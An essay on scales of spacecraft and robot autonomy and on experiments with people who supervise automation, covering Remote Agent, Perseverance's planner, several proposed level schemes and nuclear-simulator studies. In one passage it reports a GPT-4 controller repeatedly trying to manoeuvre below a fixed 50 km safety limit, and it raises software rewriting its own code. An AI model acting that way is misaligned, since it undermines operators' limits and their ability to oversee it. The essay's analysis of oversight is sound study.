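NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology, including a program named Remote Agent. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the only two goals in the program's mission profile: spend an hour a day determining the orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Remote Agent planned the steps needed to meet them. To determine the orbit, it needed pictures of asteroids, so it requested targets from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added the turns that would point the camera. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.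 When the engineers simulated a failed camera switch, Remote Agent made a new plan.

It had its own scale of six levels, from direct commands at level 1 to goals alone at level 6. The team had at first aimed for complete autonomy. They added the more detailed kinds of command after working with ground operators, according to Pell, Sawyer and colleagues in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*. Operators could send goals and timed commands together, which would put one spacecraft at both E2 and E4. They could also correct the program's information about the spacecraft, for instance by reporting a faulty sensor.

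About twenty hours after the experiment began on 17 May 1999, the engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, report that this deadlock had never appeared in more than 300 hours of system testing. Yet two years earlier they had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive by using a model checker, a program that goes through every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software.

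The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and a single command from the ground or from its own fault protection could have disabled Remote Agent completely. The engineers found the cause the same day and wrote a correction, but the mission team did not send it because it had not been tested enough. They ran a new six-hour experiment on 21 May with the error still in place. During that experiment, a lost message left Remote Agent with wrong information about the engine's state, but this did no harm. Bernard and colleagues count all the objectives as achieved. The objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, so they could all be achieved despite two software faults in a week.

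Neither fault was in the planner. The executive that locked up also runs plans that people have made on the ground, so the deadlock could in principle have happened at a lower level of autonomy too. The planner had a different weakness, which the team had measured beforehand. Remote Agent might need a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day experiment. The engineers identified 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests around them. From the results, they estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, or some 14 minutes in the two days, and they prepared procedures for that case. Bernard and colleagues argue that such software is predictable within limits, much as ordinary fault protection is. This is consistent with ADE's warning about unpredictable commands, because engineers may be able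 to set and test limits on commands that they can't predict exactly.

The second American case, the Autonomous Sciencecraft software, lasted much longer. It began running on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite in 2004 and was still flying when Sherwood, Chien and colleagues wrote *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (2007). Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2004) report that the software analysed images on board and used the results to change the satellite's plan without waiting for instructions from the ground. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, explain that the project moved planning onto the satellite from the ground, where it had traditionally been done. Casasco (2026), in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, cites the software as existing American flight experience with planning for eruptions,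 floods and breaking ice.

Earth Observing-1's planner had to fit new observations into a schedule within the spacecraft's limits, which is replanning in the ordinary sense of the word. The spacecraft would have been at E3 if it had responded to every eruption with the same stored procedure. Its level is still open to argument, because "observe anything that erupts" could be a goal or just an event with a response, and ECSS doesn't define how broad a goal must be.

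The 2022 claim could also be defended by arguing that Deep Space 1 only tested E4 rather than using it, since Remote Agent controlled only some of the spacecraft's equipment, and only for a few days. That defence is weaker for Earth Observing-1, where the software flew for years. The claim could also be read as covering only European missions, but ESA had its own experiment. Silva, Guerreiro and colleagues (2020), in *Goal-Oriented Onboard Autonomous Operations*, describe software for ESA's small satellite OPS-SAT that classifies areas in images, turns users' goals into a schedule and carries it out. They call it the first attempt to use artificial intelligence for on-board autonomy on a flying ESA mission, and name both American projects as its models.

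For level E4, the ECSS table requires only goal-oriented replanning on board. It sets no minimum duration and doesn't require the software to run the whole spacecraft. By this definition, software that met E4 flew in May 1999, six years before ECSS published the level. The claim that E4 had never flown is true only if "used" means routine operation and "goal" is defined fairly strictly.

### Perseverance's planner in daily use

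The Perseverance rover has routinely used an on-board planner since October 2023, although the planner's goals are narrow. It addresses the difficulty of predicting how much time and energy each activity will need, a problem that *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) attributes to every Mars rover so far. Operators tended to overestimate and add a margin, which left time and energy unused (JPL, 2024).

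Operators now give the rover a set of activities, some mandatory and some optional, along with the dependencies between them and limits on the battery's charge. The planner decides when each activity happens. According to JPL's presentation on the flight software, it also schedules heating and decides when the rover sleeps and wakes. It makes a new schedule when, for example, the rover wakes, an activity fails, or an activity ends well before or after its planned time.

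To save computing time, Perseverance's planner doesn't move activities it has already placed (JPL, 2025). Remote Agent's planner did revise earlier choices, and in ground tests it sometimes searched so long that it ran out of time. Perseverance's planner avoids that kind of search, but an activity placed early can shut out a later one even when another arrangement would have had room for both. On some Martian days, the ground team has to take the order of the search into account (JPL, 2025). Operators therefore keep some influence over the plan, provided they understand how the planner works.

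Whether Perseverance's planner is E4 depends on how much a planner must work out for itself. People still choose the rover's activities, whereas Remote Agent received a goal and derived the pictures and turns from it, so a strict reader could call Perseverance's planner a very flexible scheduler and grade it E3. But it also adds heating and sleep that nobody listed, and it replans to finish the day's work within the operators' limits, which fits the ECSS wording for E4 reasonably well.

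JPL dates the start of the planner's development to 2016 and the last of the desired capabilities to May 2024. The work included the software on the rover and the tools and procedures that people on the ground use with the planner.

### Hera and the missions after it

ESA's newer missions have a good deal of autonomy but little goal planning. One example is Hera, launched in 2024 to study an asteroid that a NASA probe had struck. According to Casasco, who heads the ESA section for guidance and control architecture, Hera can use its own navigation to keep its instruments pointed at the asteroid and its solar panels facing the Sun. It can also correct manoeuvres commanded from the ground. For stretches where its path is likely to be disturbed, ground controllers schedule extra manoeuvres with a planned size of zero, and the spacecraft fills in whatever correction it needs.

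None of this requires a planner that breaks a mission goal into tasks. Casasco treats mission planning separately and describes its technical readiness as "still low: gap to be closed in Europe!" He made that assessment in May 2026, more than seven years after ERGO's desert tests in Morocco. The tests are consistent with his assessment, because a planner that works on a rover in the desert is still far from one that engineers would trust on a spacecraft.

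For some missions, ESA can avoid choosing an autonomy level by specifying how long the spacecraft must operate on its own. EnVision, a planned mission to Venus, will lower its orbit by passing repeatedly through the upper atmosphere. ESA's studies found that on-board software could handle the navigation, the manoeuvres and the commands for both for seven to nine days at a time.

Ramses, which is to accompany the asteroid Apophis as it passes the Earth in 2029, will have to rely on its own navigation one week after it arrives. Correcting a path is a much lower function than planning a mission, but Ramses's manoeuvres will be too frequent for operators on the ground to approve each one. An error could also have worse consequences. A bad correction near Apophis could end in a collision, whereas if Perseverance's planner leaves out an optional activity, the mission usually loses only some science.

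## Proposals to divide the top level

Because E4 sets no limit on goals or replanning, it covers both a rover that reorders three tasks and a probe that abandons its planned survey and designs a new one. With a poor plan, the rover might lose an afternoon's work, while the probe could use up its fuel on the way to the wrong moon. Some engineers who have proposed finer steps near the top grade how demanding the goals are, and others grade how far the spacecraft may act without approval.

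### Eleven levels from 1981

The idea is older than the ECSS table. Marshall (1981), in *Goals for Air Force Autonomous Spacecraft*, defined a scale from 0 to 10 at JPL for the US Air Force, which wanted satellites that could work for up to six months without their ground stations. On the lower levels, people on the ground have to deal with most faults. From level 5 upwards, the satellite does the following:

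- Level 5: it recovers from faults that its designers specified in advance, using spare equipment if it has any.
- Level 6: it turns a general command into a detailed sequence and checks the sequence before running it.
- Level 7: it responds to changes around it that its designers defined in advance, for instance by changing orbit to escape a threat.
- Level 8: it keeps working despite hidden design errors that could cost it major objectives.
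- Level 9: it works out new tasks for itself when an anticipated change occurs, such as the failure of another satellite in its group.
- Level 10: it does the same for changes that nobody anticipated, and adapts its objectives.

E4 planning begins at about level 6. Each level includes all the levels below it, which leads to odd results. Deep Space 1's Remote Agent worked out its own tasks from goals, but a hidden design error stopped it, so it would stay below level 8 however well it planned. Level 8 is also hard to demonstrate, because engineers can test for it only with errors they already know about.

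Marshall meant the levels only as a rough measure and dealt with authority in separate goals. One requires that the ground be able to exert "executive control" over the satellite's autonomous activities, even after a series of faults. Another requires the satellite to send a message at the first opportunity after such an activity. The Air Force was aiming for level 5, to which Marshall added targets of 60 days without any loss of performance and six months with an acceptable loss.

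### Maranto's levels 3A, 3B and 4

*LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), a University of Toronto undergraduate thesis on using a large language model to control a spacecraft, proposes dividing E4 by the difficulty of the goals and the extent of the replanning. Maranto adapted the European scale because he needed a way to compare existing planning systems.

| Maranto's level | Nearest ECSS level | What the spacecraft does |
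|---|---|---|
| 0 | E1 | Follows direct commands from the ground |
| 1 | E2 | Runs a schedule that the ground made |
| 2 | E3 | Responds to events |
| 3A | E4 | Pursues simple, predefined goals with few parameters, such as a basic data collection |
| 3B | E4 | Pursues more abstract goals that take a series of operations, such as choosing the next experiment from the results of the last |
| 4 | E4 | Replaces the whole mission plan after a change of objectives, an unexpected opportunity or an emergency, with minimal help from the ground |

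Level 4 also falls within E4 on the European scale, because E4 already includes replanning. European aviation guidance has its own levels 3A and 3B, which concern human authority and are unrelated to Maranto's.

Maranto argues that understanding natural language doesn't raise a spacecraft's level. An operator who wants a picture of a crater by Friday can type the request in English or enter it in a formal goal file. If the same planner then has the same freedom to choose the time and the turns, the spacecraft is equally autonomous in both cases. If language lets operators ask for things the designers never put in the file format, the spacecraft might move from 3A to 3B, but only because its planner can achieve a wider range of goals. Marshall's scale is consistent with this, since it makes commands in "pseudo-English" optional at level 6.

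Language does affect the hazards, however. Maranto's risk analysis includes the loss of a mission because the AI misunderstands its objectives. Using his own judgement, he rates the likelihood of this at 3 out of 4 and the severity at 4 out of 4. A formal goal file would remove some of that risk without changing the level of autonomy.

Maranto's scale still does not clearly separate responding to events from pursuing goals. He puts CASPER, the planner in the Autonomous Sciencecraft software, at level 2, which corresponds to E3. Yet he describes CASPER as having a set of current goals and continually repairing its plan to meet them, which is close to the European wording for E4.

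Maranto also tested his own system in the game Kerbal Space Program, with a simulated spacecraft in orbit around Saturn's moon Enceladus. The AI model was a late-2023 version of GPT-4, so the results say little about what current models could do. He ran each of three missions five times:

- The model had to take a temperature reading below 100 kilometres. It succeeded four times. In the fifth run it lowered one side of the orbit correctly but took the reading on the other side, at 146 kilometres.
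- It had to take two readings from different orbits. It succeeded twice, which is 40 per cent, although Maranto prints 45. In one of the failures, the spacecraft escaped from Enceladus altogether.
- It had to fetch a surface sample, which the available commands made impossible. The right response was to explain this before using any fuel, and the model did so three times.

Maranto concludes that the system potentially reached levels 3B and 4. The second mission gives some support for 3B. The evidence for level 4 is very weak because he did not test replanning after faults. He also did not test two of his requirements on authority: that the spacecraft get permission before risky operations, and that mission control be able to override it.

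Maranto's thesis distinguishes three roles for an AI model on a spacecraft, which are a useful way to describe authority but aren't part of the scale. A supervisor leaves control to the ordinary flight software and steps in only when a serious fault can't wait for a response from the ground. A scientist interprets data and may point the instruments at something interesting. A pilot has primary control, including the choice of orbit. A model could handle abstract goals equally well in all three roles, but it could routinely send the spacecraft away from Enceladus only as a pilot.

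### Baker and Phillips's six levels

The scale in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) mainly grades what the spacecraft may do without approval, and it treats faults and mission plans somewhat separately. Baker works for the defence company BlueHalo and Phillips for the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

| Level | Faults and risks | Mission plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The spacecraft enters safe mode, and the ground does the rest | The ground makes them |
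| 1 | The spacecraft reports on its own condition and surroundings | The ground makes them |
| 2 | It proposes remedies, and the ground decides whether to use them | The ground makes them |
| 3 | It carries out its own remedies without approval | It proposes plans and waits for approval |
| 4 | As at level 3 | It carries out its own plans and reports the results; it helps the ground to set mission parameters |
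| 5 | As at level 3 | It also sets mission parameters itself, and reports on request |

The distinction between levels 3 and 4 would be useful to an assessor, because from level 4 upward the system carries out a bad plan without waiting for anyone to reject it. E4 includes both systems that wait and systems that do not.

The step to level 5 is less clear because Baker and Phillips don't define "mission parameter". It might be the number of pictures to take or the choice of which planet to visit. Their follow-up paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), repeats that a level 5 spacecraft develops its own mission parameters, but later states that the ground provides it with "mission directives and operational parameters". The two statements may be compatible if the ground sets broad limits and the spacecraft fills in the details. However, neither paper specifies which decisions belong to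 the ground and which to the spacecraft, so it is unclear who chooses the goals.

Reporting also becomes optional at level 5, much as it does between levels 7 and 8 of the 1978 scale. A European mission could not simply adopt optional reporting, because ECSS requires on-board software to report its significant actions at every E-level.

A single scale also groups abilities that a real spacecraft may have separately. The satellite described earlier, with an E4 planner and F1 fault management, carries out its own mission plans, as at level 4, but waits for its operators after a failure, which puts it below level 3. A rater has to ignore one of these facts or leave the satellite ungraded.

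The follow-up paper applies the same six levels to groups of satellites, ground systems and the planning software of military commanders. The scale for ground systems covers the kind of work that Claude did for Perseverance in December 2025, which the European table leaves out. Claude proposed a route and people approved it, which matches half of level 3 for ground systems. In the other half, software acts on its own plans for faults and risks without approval, which was not part of Claude's job as JPL and Anthropic describe it.

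Baker and Phillips offer the levels for education and for communication with lawmakers, officials and the public, and expect them to be useful in marketing. They acknowledge that the descriptions contain undefined terms and provide "little help to designers or builders". They also chose to leave out the complexity of the system, its surroundings and its tasks, which they plan to add later. These choices are reasonable for a scale that legislators have to understand quickly, but they mean that a certificate shouldn't depend on the scale.

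### Three scores instead of one

A washing machine runs a whole cycle without help, yet hardly anyone would call it highly autonomous. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, use this example to explain why they score two other things besides independence from people. Their framework came out of a series of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 2003 with government agencies and their contractors. It has three axes:

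- Mission complexity covers such things as the number of subtasks, the amount of teamwork and how much the machine must plan as it goes along.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and how quickly these change.
- Human independence covers how much of the planning people do, how often they intervene, how much work this gives them and what sort of instructions they send.

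Reference levels run from 0 to 10 on each axis. On the human independence axis, 0 is remote control. At levels 1 to 3, people make the decisions and interact with the machine 66 to 95 per cent of the time. At 4 to 6 they approve the machine's decisions, and at 7 to 9 they set strategic goals while it keeps them informed. At 10 they hardly interact with it at all. The washing machine can therefore score 10 for independence and close to 0 on the other axes. The percentages suit a Mars rover less well than a vehicle whose operator watches it live, because the rover's operators may spend a whole shift on a drive they can't watch.

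Huang and colleagues suggest measuring the difficulty of an environment by dividing the number of choices the robot could make by the number that would work. In an open field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If a robot can turn in eight directions and only two are passable, the ratio is 4, and if none is passable it is infinite. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a railway and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, since each leaves the robot only one way to go and that way works, even though the tunnel is much harder.

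Combining the measurements causes more trouble. In one worked example, a subtask scores 6 with a weight of 1 and 8 with a weight of 1.2. Huang and colleagues add the weighted scores and divide by the number of scores:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, would give about 7.1. With their method, a subtask that scores 10 on both measures gets 11, although the scale ends at 10. They leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total, and for now recommend using only weights of 0 and 1. Workshop participants did generally agree that a single overall number would be too simple.

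Huang and colleagues postulate that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can do, on any of the framework's axes. A rover with modest abilities on an easy plain could then pose less risk than a much more capable one in a canyon. This reasoning is close to a safety assessor's, but they present it as a hypothesis for further work and give no data to test it.

Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, object that ALFUS does not describe tasks and environments in enough detail and that its metrics lack the quantitative meaning needed for mathematical analysis. They propose separating the level of autonomy (which abilities a robot has) from the degree (how well it performs them). This split would have helped with SherpaTT, which was at E4 in Germany while achieving 9 per cent of its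 goals. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* instead separates people's involvement before a robot starts from the robot's autonomy while running.

### Two Mars rovers at E4

Two imaginary rovers can illustrate what each proposal captures. This comparison does not come from any of the works above.

Operators give the first rover, the courier, three tasks on a mapped plain: collect some soil, photograph a cliff and leave a sensor on a ridge. Its software chooses the order, can drop a task if time runs short, and starts at once without asking. If the rover is running late, the software may also raise the rover's tilt limit from 15 to 20 degrees.

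The second rover, the prospector, has 90 days to find out whether water once flowed through an unmapped valley. Its software works out the tasks and can rewrite the whole plan when it finds something interesting. But it sends each new plan to Earth and waits for approval, and only controllers on Earth can change its tilt limit. Both rovers handle ordinary faults themselves.

Maranto's scale puts the courier at 3A and the prospector at 4, or perhaps at 3B if the rater thinks that approving every plan is more than minimal help from the ground. Baker and Phillips's scale puts the courier at level 4, because it carries out its own plans, and the prospector at level 3, because it waits for approval. The two scales therefore rank the rovers in opposite orders. A rater could object that reordering three errands is too minor to count as a mission plan, but Baker and Phillips give no minimum size.

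The prospector scores higher on ALFUS for its mission and terrain, but the evidence on its human independence is mixed. Its operators assign a whole mission, which counts as more independence than assigning tasks, but they also approve its decisions, which counts as less. Averaging these two factors could easily give both rovers the same score for human independence.

| Difference | Courier | Prospector | Proposals that record it |
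|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | Operators list every errand | Operators give one aim, and the software derives the tasks | Maranto; ALFUS; Baker and Phillips only at level 5 |
| How far replanning may reach | The order of the errands, and whether to drop one | The whole 90-day plan | Maranto; ALFUS in part |
| Whether plans need approval | No | Yes | Baker and Phillips; ALFUS in part |
| Whether a veto can arrive in time | Usually not | Not needed, because the rover waits | None |
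| Whether the rover may change its own limits | Yes, the tilt limit | No | None |
| How hard the terrain is | Mapped plain | Unmapped valley | ALFUS |

The delay matters most for the courier. If a signal takes twenty minutes each way, the rover's new plan reaches Earth twenty minutes after it sets off, and a veto takes another twenty to get back. Even if the operators decided instantly, the rover would have gone 113 metres by then at SherpaTT's average speed in Germany, about 170 metres an hour. On the Moon, where a signal takes little more than a second, an attentive operator could stop the same rover almost at once, although its level of autonomy would be the same in both places.

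The prospector's team might get tired of approving plans and let the rover start each one three hours after sending it, unless a veto arrives first. The operators would then have two hours and twenty minutes to read the plan, if somebody is on duty and the radio link is working. This change would move the rover from level 5 to level 6 on the 1978 scale. Baker and Phillips have no level between waiting for approval and acting and reporting, and Maranto has no levels for approval.

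The courier rover has more modest goals, but its tilt limit could be the greatest hazard of all because its software can relax the limit by itself when the rover is late. When one of Perseverance's protections was relaxed in late 2024, people on Earth made the decision after considering how firm the ground was. Maranto's tests show why it helps to keep a limit out of the planner's control. His flight software blocked any manoeuvre that would bring the spacecraft within 50 kilometres of Enceladus. The AI model repeatedly tried to go lower in one run and chose 51 kilometres in another, but the limit held because the model could not change it.

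Maranto lists, as a thought experiment, a requirement that a spacecraft be able to rewrite the code of its own subsystems. He asks how anyone could guarantee that the new code would still pass the tests done on the ground. Allowing this would undermine much of the evidence in a safety case, but it wouldn't change the spacecraft's level on his scale. A NATO advisory group came closer to addressing this problem in 2004 with a four-level scale that, according to Baker and Phillips, has separate levels for autonomous systems that learn and those that don't.

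### Detail and agreement

Finer levels help an assessor only if different people would give the same machine the same grade. Gyagenda and Roth cite a trial of ten frameworks, including ALFUS, on six unmanned aircraft. Four of the frameworks could classify all six aircraft, and only one did so unambiguously. Even that one did not distinguish an aircraft that could fly unsupervised from one that needed supervision or one under pure remote control. The trial was small, and it tested whether the frameworks gave clear answers rather than whether independent raters agreed. Still, the results cast doubt on whether adding levels would solve the problem.

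Maranto's thesis is inconsistent about the border between its new levels 3A and 3B. He gives adjusting a trajectory based on sensor data as an example of 3B, but he grades MiRAGE, satellite software from the company AIKO, as 3A while mentioning the same ability. Two assessors who didn't devise the levels would probably classify an ability inconsistently more often than he did. On the undivided European scale, both would have chosen E4, though they would have learned less from the grade.

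Asking separate questions about goals, replanning, approval, vetoes and limits also has a drawback. Suppose two raters agree on each of the five answers 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. They will agree on all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But they can see which answer they disagree about, and some answers are easy to check. For example, an engineer can find out whether the courier waits for approval by having it make a new plan and watching whether it moves before anyone approves the plan. An engineer can't use a test like this to settle whether a goal is "simple" or "abstract".

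The list of answers also gets long. A rover with ten functions and four operating modes would need five answers for each combination, for a total of 200. A safety case may have room for that many, at least for the functions that could do serious harm. Baker and Phillips's six levels may well be enough for a minister or a journalist, who needs something shorter.

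## Experiments on people who supervise automation

An assessor needs to know more than who may veto or stop a machine, because people with that right don't always notice in time that they should use it. A safety case that relies on a supervisor depends on that person spotting the failure and then doing the machine's job competently. Psychologists have run experiments on both abilities since the 1970s. If the level of automation predicted the results well, an assessor could use it as a rough guide to how far to trust the supervisor. It predicts them to some extent in laboratory tasks, but the evidence from trained operators in realistic settings is mixed.

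The usual explanation is that people who choose every action have to follow what is happening, while people who only watch can let their attention drift. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, calls the result the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to have the information they need and be able to take over. If she is right, making a robot more reliable can make its supervisor a weaker safeguard.

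### A typical experiment

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a computer-based task into four functions: monitoring the display, working out options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, which produced levels ranging from manual control to full automation. Thirty people did the task at various levels, and several times the automation failed and they had to continue by hand.

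Experiments of this kind usually measure some or all of the following:

- Routine performance is how well the person and the machine do the task together while the automation works.
- Recovery is how well the person does the same task after the automation stops.
- Workload is how demanding the task feels, usually according to a questionnaire.
- Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is going on and what will probably happen next. A common way to measure it is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask questions such as whether a certain valve is open.

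While the computer was working, people in the 1999 experiment benefited most when it carried out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. However, awareness was higher when the computer selected the options. Both results depend on which function the computer had taken over, which a single overall level would not show.

### Eighteen experiments combined

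Single experiments often disagree, partly because they involve few people. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis (a combined analysis of earlier results) by Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors. The meta-analysis covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

The degree of automation comes from the four-function model of Parasuraman and colleagues. One system has a higher degree than another if it has a higher level on the same function, or if it automates a later function, such as selecting actions instead of only analysing information. This rule can't rank the two leak-finding robots described earlier, because one has high levels on the early functions and the other on the late ones. None of the 18 experiments compared systems that the rule can't rank.

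Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, counting results as tied when the original paper reported no significant difference. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. For example, if an experiment has three degrees of automation and performance is significantly better only at the highest, two of the three pairs of conditions follow the order of automation and one is a tie. With the standard correction for ties, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

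| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no difference in 3, worse in 1 |
| Recovery after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, little or no difference in 3, better in 1 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |

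More automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. Wickens and his co-authors call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In one of the clearest examples, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm. In their experiment, more automation had the largest possible correlations with better routine performance, lower workload and lower awareness.

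The evidence on recovery is weaker than the evidence on routine work. The team tested only for a change in the expected direction, and found a 3 per cent probability of a result this strong if automation had no effect on recovery. A test that allowed for a change in either direction would have given about 6 per cent, just missing the usual 5 per cent threshold. Rankings also leave out the size of an effect. An assessor needs to know whether a supervisor takes 5 seconds or 50 to respond, but can't work that out from a tau of −0.34.

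Endsley and Kaber's experiment is one of the 18, but it fits the pattern poorly. Awareness rose with automation, and recovery hardly followed the overall order of the levels (tau = 0.03), though it did depend on who had been carrying out the actions.

The meta-analysis is best known for finding that the harm begins when automation goes from only gathering or analysing information to also selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The team's explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they can take over more easily. For the leak-finding robots, this would mean that an operator who decides what to do about each leak is better prepared for a breakdown than one who watches the robot close valves.

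This advice is plausible, but very little evidence supports the figure of −0.90. The published values for the individual experiments indicate that only two of the six measured recovery, with taus of −0.82 and −1. A certification rule that treated the selection of actions as a firm boundary would rely mainly on those two experiments.

### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). They argue that results from simple laboratory tasks should not guide the design of complex plants. Only four of the experiments used anyone else: airline pilots in one, air traffic controllers in one and military personnel in two. With automation, routine performance improved in the pilot experiment and got worse in one of the military experiments.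 The other military experiment and the one with air traffic controllers found no significant difference.

Of those four experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured recovery. The twenty controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the meta-analysis counted the result as no effect. The realistic experiments therefore gave the trade-off little support, but they hardly tested recovery, the part that matters most for safety.

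Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report a more direct test. Eight licensed crews of three operated a full simulator of a nuclear power plant at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. A computer system took them through the plant's written procedures at four degrees of automation, from manual to highly automated. The crews began by testing the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The best response was to close a second valve that blocked the flow through the first. Later, a new disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve a problem again.

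More automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the fault. Their situation awareness increased, which is the opposite of the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve broke while the computer system that supported the crews kept working. More help from a working system might well make a broken valve easier to handle. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support system itself fails or gives bad advice.

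Both kinds of failure matter to an assessor. A blocked corridor is a fault in a robot's surroundings, much like the stuck valve, and the robot's software may help the operator deal with it. But most interventions with AutoInspect's robot at the fusion reactor were restarts of the whole system, which is closer to what Wickens and colleagues meant. The Halden experiment gives some reassurance about the first kind of failure and almost none about the second.

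They also questioned how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen this method to avoid interrupting the crews, which is sensible, but a rating given afterwards can't establish what the crew knew when the valve stuck.

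The operators' opinions supported the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying involved. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports less weight because performance had not changed. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation improved it while making the crews' recovery worse.

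Another concern was that, with only eight crews, the experiment may have had low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios, which raised the power to 0.94 by their calculation, and still found no significant effect on response time or performance. This largely answers the objection about power, but not the one about what failed, because the added data were of the same kind.

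Two earlier Halden-related studies had similar results, but also had weaknesses. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe a 2002 experiment on a French simulator, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting workload, awareness or the handling of failures. One of their slides lists the participants as licensed operators, but another lists most of them as engineers. The participants also worked alone instead of in crews, and did not have to use the automated system.

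In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when the operators had lost track of what was happening. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators were following events. After experts examined the 17 probable cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not shown the expected decline.

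Other realistic experiments have come closer to the laboratory results. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for emergencies at a nuclear plant. With more automation, operators performed better and had a lower workload, but their awareness decreased. In *Impact of automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015) tested expert operators on a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. Realism alone therefore doesn't explain why the Halden crews showed no trade-off. The type of failure and the way of measuring awareness are at least as likely to be responsible.

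### Grading realistic work

A 1998 Halden experiment casts doubt on whether anyone can grade realistic work by level of automation. The researchers designed six realistic scenarios that differed in both complexity and automation, rather than changing the automation within one task. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified each scenario as having high or low automation.

Years later, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check these classifications against the simulator's records. They looked at how many automatic devices had been active and for how long, and how often operators had done an automatic device's job by hand. They combined these figures in various ways, such as subtracting the number of manual replacements from the number of automatic actions.

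The choice of formula can change the result. In an invented scenario, automatic devices act 40 times for a total of 5 minutes, and operators step in 10 times for a total of 20 minutes. Subtracting the operators' actions from the devices' gives a score of +30, so the scenario looks highly automated, but doing the same with minutes gives −15, so it looks mostly manual.

Jamieson and Skraaning found that almost any classification of the six scenarios was possible, and that none of their formulas reproduced the experts' judgement. They offer the "pessimistic interpretation" that levels may be abstractions with no basis in real work. A milder reading is that a scenario involves dozens of functions and has no single level. Even on that reading, an assessor would still have trouble applying laboratory results to a real control room, because the experiments changed one or two functions at a time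 and a real upgrade may change twenty.

### The dispute over designing by levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy. The board objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operators work together. It also observed that a system's functions can be at different levels at the same time and can change level during a mission. It proposed instead that designers decide which functions to hand over to the computer at each stage of a mission, consider everyone involved from the operator to the commander, and make trade-offs explicit, such as the one between performing very well in expected conditions and coping with surprises.

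Human factors researchers had a similar argument in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises. David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment with Endsley, wrote the opening paper (2018). He criticised the levels because experiments had given inconsistent results and models based on the levels may not describe how people behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep the levels and make them more detailed. Kaber (2019) explains in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* that designers need descriptions of how people actually respond to each level.

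Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help. Since the early 1950s, researchers have wanted to predict performance from how work is divided between people and machines, but they still lack most of the data they need. Kaber had argued that levels are convenient and that designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't convenient for designers of safety-critical equipment, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it.

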